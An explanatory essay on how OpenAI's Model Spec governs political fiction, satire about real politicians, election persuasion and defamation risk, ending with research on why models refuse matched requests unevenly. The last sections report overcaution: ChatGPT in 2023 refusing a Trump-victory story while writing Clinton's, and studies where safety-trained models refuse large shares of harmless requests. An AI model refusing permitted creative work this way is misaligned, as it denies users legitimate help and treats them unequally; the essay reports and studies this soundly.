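OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The edition of 29 October 2026 adjusted some of the models' default behaviour, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

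Mowshowitz compared the latest edition with the previous one and found that the absolute limits were unchanged and the order of precedence among instructions was fundamentally the same. The October 2025 edition is therefore a good guide to OpenAI's general approach, though the wording of particular rules may have changed since.

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root rule. OpenAI can vary system-level rules between products. Businesses that build on the models can change developer-level rules, and businesses and users can change user-level defaults by explicitly asking. Guidelines are the weakest, because context alone can override them. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

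OpenAI's rules make truthfulness and objectivity user-level defaults. The company explained in March 2026 that it wanted these to change only when someone explicitly asks, so that the change is visible. A company selling homework software could therefore require a factual note after every political story, and a pupil could not switch it off, because the company's instructions outrank the pupil's. In ChatGPT, where no such company is involved, a user could ask the model to leave notes out.

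### What a fictional frame changes

Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default answer factual questions from the evidence and describe several views on moral ones. But when someone asks for role play or creative help, the model should comply "without attempting to impose an objective point of view". For example, a model writing a thriller can have a campaign aide insist that the vote was rigged without adding another character to contradict him.

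The rule against lying also allows invention. In one sample request, a user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up government statistics. The approved reply gives an unemployment rate of 2.3 per cent, attributes it to the Ministry of Finance and offers to invent more. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The rule on factual accuracy also exempts creative writing, role play and counterfactual reasoning. An essay on how a second Trump term might have gone if he had won in 2020 would count as counterfactual reasoning.

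Searle held that a text is fiction because its author intends it to be. OpenAI's test depends instead on what the user expects, which a model can usually judge from the request. But the test doesn't cover people who read the text later. A stranger who sees the unemployment figure on social media, credited to a ministry, can't know that somebody asked for satire.

OpenAI's honesty rule says models should not mislead third parties by default, but in practice OpenAI leaves much of this problem to its usage policies. It wants models to comply with businesses' requests "without trying to police the truth", and warns that customers who use the results to mislead others may be breaking those policies. In its discussion of spam and scams, OpenAI reasons that the harm depends on what people do with the text. This is fair, since the model can't see how the text is used outside the conversation. But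 it means that the main protection against a fake election bulletin is a policy the hoaxer is already willing to break, along with any monitoring OpenAI does.

Some root rules apply equally to fiction. OpenAI bars sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real", and detailed instructions for making weapons in any context. In one of its examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the terrorist group ISIS. OpenAI rejects a reply that disowns the group's views and then supplies the pamphlet, so adding a disclaimer doesn't make a text that breaks a root rule acceptable.

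### Real politicians in invented scenes

Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, models may write political content about a specific politician, party or campaign if it is for a broad audience. Under a separate user-level default, models should avoid gratuitous abuse or negativity towards individuals unless someone explicitly asks for it. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to make fun of him, and the approved reply jokes about his hairline.

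The professor was inviting jokes about himself, but a senator has not agreed to appear in a bribery scene. The rule doesn't require the target's consent, though, so an explicit request for harsh satire seems to be enough. Inventing a crime is also different from being rude, and the sample about satire involves false statistics, which accuse nobody.

Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists the risk that a model shares inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. The passage is about mistakes, such as a model wrongly telling a user that someone has a criminal record. A user who requests a bribery scene knows the bribe is invented, so the model has made no mistake. But if people share the scene without saying it is fiction, the senator may suffer much the same damage.

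The root rule on privacy would do little to protect the senator. It would stop a model from putting his personal phone number in the story, but an invented bribe reveals nothing private. A system-level rule requiring models to operate within the law could matter more, because in some countries a false accusation can be defamatory even in a novel if readers recognise the target. If local law requires a model to omit something that the Model Spec would otherwise allow, OpenAI requires the model to tell the user what kind of information it removed and why. On that basis, a model that renames the senator to comply with a defamation law should tell the user.

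The October 2026 edition may strengthen the senator's position. It makes care one of the five values behind the rules, and Newsroom America reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work. The senator is plainly one of them. It is harder to say how much that should count against a novelist's request, because faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, favours writing the scene.

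### Elections and political persuasion

OpenAI's main restriction on political writing is a root rule, so a request for fiction can't override it. The October 2025 edition bars models from producing content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. Its examples include a letter aimed at 32-year-old Black men to win their support for abortion bans, and a campaign advert playing on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party. The rule allows political content for a general audience if it doesn't exploit a particular group's characteristics. OpenAI describes this as a cautious approach to models' growing ability to persuade.

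In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he may vote for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him, but may give him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate. OpenAI reasons that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

The same reasoning applies to stories. A thriller about a crooked county official, written for anyone who likes thrillers, is content for a broad audience. But suppose a user wants a story to stop his uncle voting, and mentions that the uncle is a retired policeman who is afraid of crowds. A story about a riot at a polling station would be much like another of OpenAI's examples, a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse to write that letter,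 but it may offer a persuasive one that targets nobody in particular.

The rule does little to limit persuasion that works on people in general. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages that changed readers' opinions, and OpenAI's models could write many like them without breaking the rule. A ban on all political persuasion would reduce this influence, but it would also rule out campaign speeches, newspaper columns and many novels. OpenAI prohibits the kinds of manipulation that are easiest to identify, and says it wants its models to write a wider range of political content.

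Limits on volume come mostly from OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit campaigning, lobbying, and generating political messaging at scale. A model can detect when one user asks for two hundred versions of an election bulletin, but it may not when the requests are spread across two hundred accounts. OpenAI can look for patterns across accounts.

The manipulation rule depends on the audience and treats election night like any other evening. A bulletin announcing a winner during the count could be meant for the whole country, and so fall outside the rule. OpenAI's red-line principles come closer to covering it, with a broader commitment not to allow people to use its models to erode "participation in civic processes". A bulletin that leads people to think voting has already ended could do that. One announcing the winner after the polls have closed can't stop anyone voting, though it can still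 cause a good deal of anger.

A model may also have to act on what the user reveals about the purpose of a request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it, but should refuse if the user says he wants to buy enough explosives to fill the bomb. Similarly, a user might ask for a fake bulletin and add that he will post it to keep the other party's supporters from voting. If deceiving voters this way is illegal where he lives, the model should refuse, even though it might have written the same bulletin for a novelist.

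OpenAI does not want models to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A model can ask whether the bulletin is for a novel or a comedy sketch if the answer would help it write a better bulletin. Otherwise it has to rely on the context it has. That may now include past conversations and memories, since the October 2026 edition has a new subsection on using them to understand what people want. If a user has spent six weeks drafting a political thriller, the model has good reason to treat a request for a bulletin as part of the book.

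### Whether the model must add a note

The creative-work rule gives models little reason to add factual notes to fiction, but it doesn't forbid them outright, because a note after the story could leave the story's point of view intact. Someone who favours notes could also cite the honesty rule, which tells models not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. That argument is stronger when the model has invented a legal power than when it has changed the winner at the user's request.

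OpenAI's other samples suggest that short notes are acceptable when there is a particular reason for them. In one, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved reply begins with a note that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions, then makes the case. However, that request is for an argument about the real world, and a monologue by a Stalinist character would come under the more permissive rule for creative work.

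Another pair of samples concerns the phrase "all lives matter". If an English-speaking user asks whether all lives matter right after asking about Black lives, the model should mention that people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. If someone asks the same question in Korean, with no such context, it should simply agree. A model following this approach would not add a note to a story merely because the subject is controversial.

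OpenAI's guideline on users' long-term goals provides some support for corrections. OpenAI asks models to assume that users want to learn and find the truth, and to correct factual inaccuracies gently where that serves them. If the user isn't interested, the model should drop the matter. This would allow one remark after a story about election fraud, but would count against repeating it after every chapter. Because this is a guideline, it gives way to the user-level rule on creative work if the two conflict.

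The October 2026 edition warns against overinterpreting what people want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it guesses they will eventually make. If a novelist rejects a note, the model should therefore write the next chapter without one.

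Notes can also cause problems when a business feeds a model's output straight into other software. In such cases, OpenAI wants the model to return exactly what the business asked for, with no added comment. If a publisher's drafting tool requested only the text of a chapter, the model would include no note, and the publisher would have to decide whether readers need one.

### Treating both sides alike

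A root rule on fairness in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules requires models to apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. For example, if two students, Mike and Maria, submit identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, they should receive the same mark. The rule mainly concerns demographic details and protected traits, but under it models should also ignore irrelevant details in general. The winning candidate's party looks like an irrelevant detail in a request for an alternate history. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote a story in which Clinton won but refused to write one in which Trump won, which would be hard to defend under this rule.

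OpenAI also discourages models from avoiding controversial subjects. An earlier edition of its rules let them discuss any idea at all, provided that doing so would not seriously harm anyone. The October 2025 edition adds that refusing to discuss a polarising event is a form of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the existing account. A model that refused to write any story about the 2020 election would treat the parties equally but would still go against this guideline.

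For factual questions, OpenAI wants models to favour the positions with the strongest evidence. If a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 election, the model should say no. If another asks whether Georgia's rules caused Stacey Abrams to lose the 2018 governor's race, it should explain the disagreement. This is fair, because the same standard can produce different answers when the evidence differs. But that difference is a poor reason to write one story and refuse the other, since OpenAI tells models not to impose an objective view on creative work.

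Businesses have more freedom to take sides. In another sample, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the user may not know about the instruction. A partisan magazine could presumably set up a story generator that always casts its own party as the heroes. OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter standard, which bars third parties' customisation from introducing biases that could undermine users' ability to form their own opinions. Users of other products built on the same models have less assurance of equal treatment.

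According to Constantin, the October 2026 edition still lets the model take a side when asked and otherwise has it approach questions objectively.

| Question | OpenAI's position in October 2025 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fictional frame change what the model may write? | Yes for untrue statements and one-sided views, but not for content that root rules bar in any context | Users can ask for strict accuracy; nobody outside OpenAI can lift a root rule |
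| May real politicians appear? | Yes, in political content for a broad audience; gratuitous abuse needs an explicit request | Businesses and users, within privacy rules and the law |
| What does OpenAI bar around elections? | Manipulation aimed at particular people or groups; usage policies also bar campaigning and mass political messaging | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Must the model add a note? | It should not impose an objective view on creative work, though a brief correction may sometimes be suitable | Businesses and users |
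| Must it treat both sides alike? | Yes, by applying the same standards to similar requests | Nobody outside OpenAI, though a business can choose a political viewpoint |

### A story that asserts a disputed cause

The rules are hardest to apply to a dramatisation. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a realistic story in which Abrams loses the 2018 election because of voter suppression, and the model writes that officials closed nine polling places in one county a week before the vote. The user asked for voter suppression as the cause but not for this detail, which may or may not be true.

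The exception for creative writing allows the model to invent polling place closures in a story about a real election. But that exception applies where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, and OpenAI's satire sample is an easy case because the user explicitly asks for false statistics. Someone who requests a realistic story about a real election may assume that the model based any details they didn't specify on the record. If users reasonably expect the background to be accurate, the invented closures mislead them, even though they know the story is fiction.

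The answer depends on whether "a reasonable expectation of truth" applies to the story as a whole or to each claim in it. Judging the whole story is simpler and suits novelists, who don't want to justify every detail. Judging each claim fits the evidence on story errors better, but the model would have to guess which details users take as real. OpenAI's order of precedence doesn't help, because the rules on honesty, factual accuracy and creative work are all user-level defaults. The user can settle the matter by telling the model to invent freely or to keep to the record, though few would think to do so before seeing the story.

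The wording of a request can also cause difficulty. "Write a story in which fraud costs Trump the election" sets up a fictional premise, but "Write a story about how fraud cost Trump the election" could come from someone who believes it happened and may expect the story to be broadly true. The August 2026 guidance on false premises would presumably allow the model to correct that belief. For the equivalent request about Abrams, the model could say only that people disagree about the cause. The fairness rule permits this difference in treatment because it is based on evidence, but a Republican who compared the replies might not believe that the evidence was the reason.

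A sympathetic story about the Capitol riot may fall under a different rule. OpenAI bars content that praises or endorses extremist agendas promoting violence, but allows critical or factual discussion in contexts such as news reporting, history and education. It is unclear whether writing a narrator who is proud of breaking into the building counts as praise. The model would first have to decide whether the rioters had an extremist agenda, and much of Americans' disagreement about the riot is over that question. It could then read the rule permissively and separate the narrator's opinions from the author's, as readers of novels normally do. It could also read the rule more cautiously, because a proud first-person account could serve as propaganda if someone copied it out of the story.

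More examples would help models and users with cases like these, but only if OpenAI chose difficult ones. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 edition is that many of its added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do when considerations conflict.

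## Choosing a response: the options and five worked requests

OpenAI's rules often allow more than one reply to a request. If a user asks for a thriller about a stolen election, the model could write it as asked, add a note, or replace a real company with an invented one. Each choice can leave someone worse off, whether the user, a person named in the story, or a stranger who reads a copy.

### What a model can do with a request

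Writing the story as asked is the natural default, because every other reply leaves out something the user requested or adds something they didn't. The model can still get the background details right wherever the user hasn't specified them.

Adding a note makes most sense when the story contains one particular invention that the model can correct.

The model can also replace a real person or company with an invented one. This protects the original only if readers can't recognise it, so the model has to change the history and the location as well as the name. For example, readers would still recognise Dominion in a voting-machine company called "Dominyon".

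If the text could pass as a news report, the model can change its form. For example, it could write a newsroom scene in which two editors argue about whether to publish a bulletin announcing that a candidate has won, rather than writing the bulletin itself. The scene gives the reader the same information without giving a hoaxer a headline to copy.

Sometimes the model should ask a question before writing. It should choose one where any answer helps it write the plot, such as "Does the company turn out to be guilty?" "Is this for a novel?" is a poor question because anybody can say yes. One question is usually enough, and a user who has to answer four before getting a short story may feel distrusted.

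Finally, the model can decline one part and write the rest. It might write a chapter about forged postal ballots without including a usable ballot template. It should tell the user what it left out. If it has substituted an invented name or changed the form without the user's agreement, it should disclose that too, because the change is a partial refusal and a novelist may not notice it for several chapters.

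### Three general policies

A lab also needs a general policy, since its staff can't consider each request. The most permissive policy is for the model to write nearly everything, and to stop only when the user reveals a plan to deceive or the text would break a rule that covers all writing. People who favour this argue that users should be as free to write about politics with a model as without one. Novelists have also long portrayed real politicians harshly. In Philip Roth's *The Plot Against America* (2004), the aviator Charles Lindbergh wins the 1940 presidential election and his government persecutes American Jews.

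The expected harm is also small. Based on field experiments on films and broadcasts, a story has perhaps a one in 25 chance of changing a given reader's opinion, and many chatbot stories have only one reader. Suppose one in every thousand people who ask for a stolen-election story plans to post it as fact. A model that refused all of them would disappoint the other 999 and only inconvenience that person, who could write the post without help.

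These arguments are convincing for stories but much less so for fictional news reports. Nobody would mistake Roth's novel for news, and Lindbergh had been dead for thirty years when it came out. The share of dishonest users may be one in a thousand for a short story, but it is probably higher for a bulletin announcing the result of next week's election. One successful hoax like that could mislead a lot of voters.

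A more cautious policy is to take extra care when a story dramatises a live falsehood, meaning a false claim that many people currently believe or may soon act on. Its supporters can point to scale, since a novelist may take years to write one book, whereas the people behind the AI-written Facebook pages published almost a million posts in two years. Copies of a story also lose their labels, and a false claim does more damage just before a vote. Such beliefs have hurt people. Michigan Public (2025) reported that officials at Smartmatic, a voting technology company, received death threats after Fox News aired false claims that it had rigged the 2020 election. These threats are evidence of what such a belief can lead to, but they followed news broadcasts, so they aren't evidence that a thriller would spread it.

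However, someone has to decide which falsehoods count, and a lab's staff may notice the other party's falsehoods more readily than their own party's. Live disputes are also what political novelists most want to write about. Training a model to be cautious about one claim could make it cautious about the whole subject, which may be why ChatGPT refused the Trump story in 2023. A lab can avoid much of this by making the model cautious only about specific content in the text, such as a secret crime by a real company or a result for an unfinished vote. The model would then treat the 2020 election like any other unless the text contained one of those things.

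The third policy is to decline all fiction about contested events. This is simple and even-handed. The model doesn't have to judge anyone's motives, users know what to expect, and neither side can complain that the other got a better story. But refusing is also a stance, as OpenAI acknowledges in its guidelines. Novelists, teachers and satirists would all lose something useful, and most of the stories the policy prevented would have harmed nobody.

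The rule is also harder to apply than it looks, because people willing to deny what happened could restrict what everyone else writes about. A party that lost an election, for example, could put that election off limits by refusing to accept the result.

### How the policies answer five requests

The permissive and cautious policies give similar answers to three of these requests. They disagree about the voting-machine company and the wire report.

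| Request | Write nearly everything | Take care with live falsehoods | Decline all such fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story in which Trump wins in 2020 | Write it | Write it, with an honest cause for the victory | Decline |
| A short story in which Clinton wins in 2016 | Write it | Write it, with an honest cause for the victory | Decline |
| A thriller in which a real, named voting-machine company rigs a count | Write it with the real name | Write it with an invented company and tell the user | Decline |
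| A "fictional" wire report of results for a vote next week | Write it with the word "fiction" in the headline | Decline the report and offer a scene or a template | Decline |
| A play about a massacre that a government denies, told by a perpetrator | Write it | Write it from the documented record, with a note | Decline, because the denial makes the event contested |

### Trump in 2020 and Clinton in 2016

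A short story in which Trump wins in 2020 needs no note, because most readers remember the real result. The model should write it as asked and make the changed outcome clear in the opening lines. OpenAI's rules on creative work allow such a story.

If the user hasn't said how Trump wins, the model has to decide, and it can do so honestly by using the real vote margins. About 43,000 votes in total separated the candidates in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. If Trump had won all three, the electoral vote would have been tied at 269 each and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president. A writer could build a good story on that without inventing forged ballots. But if the model wrote that those three states gave Trump an outright majority, it would be making an error that few readers would catch.

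The answer would change if the story had Trump win because a judge uncovered thousands of forged ballots. The model should still write it, but because many people already believe this accusation, it should add a sentence or two at the end saying that courts and recounts found no such fraud.

The model should handle the Clinton story the same way. Clinton received nearly three million more votes than Trump nationally but lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, so a small change in those states is enough to make her president.

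The Clinton story would need a note if she won after investigators discovered that Russian hackers had altered the vote totals. Russia did interfere in the 2016 campaign, but investigators found no evidence that it changed any votes. A model that adds a note about forged ballots in one story should add one about hacked totals in the other.

### A real company rigs the count

Suppose the user wants the villain to be Smartmatic or Dominion Voting Systems, which many Trump supporters accused of stealing the 2020 election. The plot has the same problems as any story of secret fraud, and it also makes a real business the culprit. Bloomberg Government's *Smartmatic Wins Defamation Ruling Against MyPillow’s Lindell* reports that a judge said the only evidence on the design of Smartmatic's technology shows that the company did not build it to steal elections.

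Both companies have sued people who said otherwise. Fox News agreed to pay Dominion $787.5 million in April 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Fox News headed for trial, again, over 2020 election fraud claims* (2025). Smartmatic wants $2.7 billion from Fox, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence this April, according to Rubenfeld's *Smartmatic must continue giving Fox records from US bribery case* (2026). Those suits are about statements Fox presented as news. Courts treat fiction differently, though it isn't exempt from defamation law.

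In the United States, defamation is roughly a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not refer to spite. If courts applied this test literally to fiction, novelists would always be acting with actual malice, because they know that their scenes are invented.

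A California appeals court rejected that reading in *De Havilland v. FX* (2018). The actress Olivia de Havilland had sued over *Feud*, a television drama in which her character gives an interview that never took place and calls her sister a bitch. She claimed that the series showed her in a false light, which California courts treat much like libel. She lost, partly because the portrayal was mostly flattering. The judges also held that writing fiction about a real person is not in itself actual malice. Even if the makers should have foreseen that viewers would take a damaging impression as fact, de Havilland would have had to show that they meant to convey that impression, or knew or recklessly ignored that viewers would take it as fact.

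A rigged election is a much more serious accusation than a rude word about a sister, and a case against Netflix shows how a drama can lead to a defamation claim. Fiona Harvey says she is the model for Martha, the stalker in the series *Baby Reindeer*. Martha has two convictions for stalking and a five-year prison sentence, while Harvey reportedly has no such conviction. In 2024 Judge Gary Klausner let Harvey's claim go ahead. According to TheWrap, he saw "a major difference between stalking and being convicted of stalking". The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away* explains that the series opened with the words "This is a true story", while the earlier stage version had said "based on a true story". Changing Harvey's name didn't protect Netflix, because viewers soon found her online.

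Harvey has not won yet. Netflix's appeal delayed the case for about a year, until the appeals court said in October 2026 that it lacked jurisdiction. This was probably because of a decision that Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025) describe, in which the same court barred defendants from immediately appealing a judge's refusal to dismiss this kind of suit early. Harvey then filed a longer complaint, as Patton (2026) reported in *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint*, and is seeking more than $150 million. The jury trial is due in May 2027, according to C21Media's *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*.

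Other cases have depended on what viewers would believe. In *The Laundromat*, a comic film about offshore finance, Netflix used the real names of the founders of the law firm Mossack Fonseca. They sued and lost. ICIJ's *Judge rejects Panama Papers law firm’s libel case against Netflix* reports that the judge thought no reasonable viewer would take the film as objective fact. The judge also said the film didn't show the two men taking part in their clients' crimes.

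The former prosecutor Linda Fairstein had more success with her suit over *When They See Us*, a drama about five teenagers wrongly convicted of rape. According to the law firm Steptoe, a court let her sue over scenes that show her hiding DNA evidence from the defence, because viewers could reasonably think the filmmakers knew something the public didn't. A reader could easily think the same about a thriller in which a real company secretly rigs a count.

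Even a passing remark in fiction can lead to a lawsuit. A character in *The Queen's Gambit* says the chess champion Nona Gaprindashvili had never faced men, but she had played at least 59 by 1968 (Fordham IPLJ, 2022). She sued Netflix, and the judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that the show being fiction "does not insulate Netflix from liability" (Washington Examiner, *Netflix ordered to face defamation case over The Queen's Gambit*, 2022). The two sides later settled.

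Someone who believes an accusation may have a better defence than a novelist who made it up. *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart* (Johnson, 2026) describes a suit over *The Deep Rig*, a film in which a man claims that the Dominion executive Eric Coomer boasted of making sure Trump would lose. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled for the producer, Patrick Byrne, because Coomer could not clearly prove that Byrne doubted the story. Coomer also sued Mike Lindell, another Trump ally, and in March 2026 a judge upheld the jury's verdict against Lindell, according to the law firm Benesch.

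A novelist who invents a crime can't claim he believed it happened. He is protected because readers recognise the book as fiction, and he loses that protection if he posts a chapter as news. These cases are all American and concern the people who published a work, so they don't establish how much responsibility a lab would bear for a chapter its model wrote and a user posted.

The best reply to this request is to write the thriller about an invented company and to tell the user before the story begins that the company is invented. Thriller readers are used to fictional corporations, so the change does little harm to the novel, and it spares a real company's staff another accusation. The invented company needs its own history, since Harvey's case suggests that changing the name isn't enough if the biography is still recognisable. The model should also avoid opening with "based on true events",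 which it might otherwise add because so many thrillers begin that way.

Supporters of the permissive policy could object that this makes a model stricter than the law. The judges in *De Havilland* said film-makers don't need permission to portray real people, and gave HBO's drama about Sarah Palin as an example. California's courts still tend to agree. In March 2026, according to Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California*, an appeals court sided with Netflix against a drag performer who said a minor character used her likeness. This is a good argument for keeping a real senator in a satire about his voting record, but it is less persuasive when the plot depends on a real company committing an invented serious crime.

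The story could keep the real name if the company turned out to be innocent, for example if everyone suspects Smartmatic until the hero discovers that a candidate's aide changed the totals. It could also keep the name if it used only what is on the record. US prosecutors have charged Smartmatic in a bribery case, and the Washington Examiner's *Fox News granted additional discovery in Smartmatic voting machine case* mentions the indictment. A character could mention the charge, but an indictment is not a conviction, and this one has nothing to do with rigging American votes.

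### Results for a vote next week

The user calls the wire report fictional, but people can easily copy it without that label, and readers have no real result to compare it with. If it appeared before the polls closed, supporters of either candidate might see no point in voting.

The law offers little reassurance here either. In *De Havilland*, the judges contrasted *Feud* with a tabloid article about Clint Eastwood's love life that the actor said was entirely false. They noted that the makers of *Feud* had not invented a whole "article" for money. An invented wire report is much closer to the tabloid article.

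The model should decline to write a realistic election report with real candidates and vote totals, and should offer something that would serve an honest user nearly as well. For a novelist, it could write a scene in which a campaign manager reads the result aloud to a silent room. Journalists who prepare reports before an election need the background and structure in advance, so it could give them a template with blanks for the winner and the figures. It can write the full report for a comedian who wants the candidate to win with 140 per cent of the vote, because readers will see from the impossible figure that it is a joke.

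The permissive policy is hardest to defend for this request, though its supporters can fairly point out that a determined hoaxer could fill in the template. The hoaxer would still have to invent the result and make the figures add up, but that is a small obstacle, and the stronger reason for declining is that honest users lose so little.

The date matters most. If the vote had taken place four years ago and the report reversed a well-known result, the model could write it as alternate history. It could also write the report now if the election were in an invented country.

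### A play about a massacre that a government denies

A government can make a massacre a contested event by denying it, even when graves, witnesses and forensic reports leave no serious doubt that it happened. The denial is the falsehood here, and a play that shows the killing agrees with the evidence. A model that was cautious about every disputed subject would wrongly treat the play as the problem.

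The user wants the story told by a perpetrator, who will probably lie, boast or blame his orders. The play may be good even if no other character ever corrects him. Audiences can listen to a murderer for two hours without coming to approve of murder, and OpenAI's rule against praising violent extremism allows a narrator whose pride the rest of the play exposes. The model might ask whether he admits the killings by the end, since that would affect almost every speech.

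Accurate details matter more here than in the election stories, because many people in the audience will know the event only from the play. If investigators counted 400 dead and the narrator says 900, the government can use the mistake to dismiss the rest of the play. The model should take the date, place and death toll from the record, unless the narrator has a reason to lie about them. A short note after the script can separate what investigators established from what the playwright invented, and a theatre could print it in the programme.

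A government that denies a massacre may also outlaw writing about it. Under OpenAI's rules, the model might then have to leave out the killings and tell the playwright it had done so.

If the play instead showed the victims staging the massacre, it would dramatise the government's falsehood. The model should then handle it like the story about forged ballots, with a note stating what investigators found. If the play named a living soldier as the killer, it would accuse a real person of murder, so the model should suggest an invented soldier unless a court had convicted the real one.

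## Why matched requests get uneven treatment, and how people read it

A lab can write even-handed rules and still release a model that treats the two political sides differently. Matched requests are alike in every respect that should matter but favour different sides, such as a request for a story in which Trump wins in 2020 and one for a story in which Clinton wins in 2016. If a model refuses only the first, many people will assume that someone at the lab wanted that result. In early 2023, OpenAI's staff could not say why such refusals occurred.

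### What OpenAI knew in early 2023

Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* reports that OpenAI researchers had noticed a category of requests that ChatGPT refused but should have answered. The best-known example was its refusal to write a poem praising Trump, which a tweet with 29 million views had publicised. Semafor heard that OpenAI had never created a rule or trained ChatGPT specifically to avoid discussing Trump.

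Semafor suggested that ChatGPT may have learned to associate Trump's name with the kind of text its raters disliked, because they would have marked down incendiary replies and the internet contains a great deal of abuse about him. Outsiders could not check this, and OpenAI's staff had an interest in denying that they had written a partisan rule. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, thought some of the disclaimers looked "hard coded". But Patterico's results are evidence against a deliberate rule, since a lab that wanted to favour Democrats would have had no reason to refuse the Clinton story too.

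ChatGPT's own explanations for refusing are poor evidence either way. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they may have little to do with why it refused.

In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI said that making ChatGPT was more like training a dog than ordinary programming. Unlike an ordinary program, a trained model may have no line of code that an engineer can identify as blocking a request. OpenAI accepted that many complaints about bias were valid, and promised its reviewers clearer instructions on bias and on "controversial figures and themes". It also planned to release aggregated demographic information about the reviewers.

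### Raters and training text

The guidelines gave raters some help with politics. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) describes a section on "culture war" topics such as abortion and transgender rights. ChatGPT could write an argument for using more fossil fuels, but it was not supposed to argue in its own voice for genocide or terrorist attacks. Neither example helps a rater judge a story in which the candidate who lost a real election wins it.

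Raters who have to use their own judgement may differ by party, and training can enlarge the difference. Suppose six in ten raters want the model to refuse the Trump story, and four in ten want it to refuse the Clinton story. A model that learns to give the more popular reply could refuse the first nearly every time and the second hardly ever, though the raters were almost evenly split on both.

The text a model learns from may also favour one side. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes research by Ceron and colleagues, who sorted the political content of English training data and found that most of it leaned left. This probably explains the tone of stories better than it explains refusals. Journalists wrote a lot in 2016 about what a first woman president would mean, so a model has plenty of material for a story about Clinton's victory celebrations.

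Some differences come from what the chatbot has been told about the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it had inferred. When it had no such information, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. If two people get different replies to the same story request, their histories with the chatbot may therefore be the reason.

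### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Labs teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied what else a model learns from these pairs. One of their examples is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training also pairs the refusal with "create a video" and "Can you help me".

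To measure the effect, the researchers removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. Before this training, a version of Meta's Llama 3 refused about 4 per cent of these harmless remainders. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the training gave four times as much weight to harmless requests, it still refused 71 per cent. It refused less often when the remainders were paraphrased more loosely, but it still refused 45 per cent of the loosest paraphrases.

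Election stories can have the same problem. If a lab trains a model to refuse "write an article proving that Trump won the 2020 election", what is left of that request without the harmful part is very close to Hochman's request. Few people ask for an article proving that Clinton became president, so a lab would have little reason to train a refusal for it.

Published fact-checks could add to the imbalance because they are a convenient source of examples of misinformation. Fact-checkers have written much more about claims of fraud in 2020 than about claims of altered vote totals in 2016. They may have good reason, since prominent politicians repeated the 2020 claims for years. But fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and a model trained on their work can become too cautious about a whole subject when only certain statements about it are false.

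*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training led models to reject more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that looked toxic. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that formulaic refusals in the training data make models more sensitive to superficial cues, such as individual words.

Xue and colleagues tried to fix this by training the model to answer harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. When these examples replaced general-purpose harmless ones, the share of ordinary mathematics problems the model refused fell from 96 to 1 per cent. However, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on one safety test rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent. A lab could apply the method by adding complete Trump victory stories to its training examples. The researchers used small models trained to refuse very heavily, so commercial models should show a milder version of the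 problem.

### Filters and chance

The simplest filters look for keywords. A list that includes "stolen election" or "rigged voting machines" will catch more stories that appeal to Trump's supporters. It will also catch a novel in which a journalist disproves the accusation of fraud.

A lab can instead have a model judge the text, but models judge politics unevenly too. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content and only 2 per cent of far-right content. They often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A filter based on those labels would block more left-wing text, the opposite of what conservatives complained about in 2023. Both rates are so low that building such a filter would be unwise.

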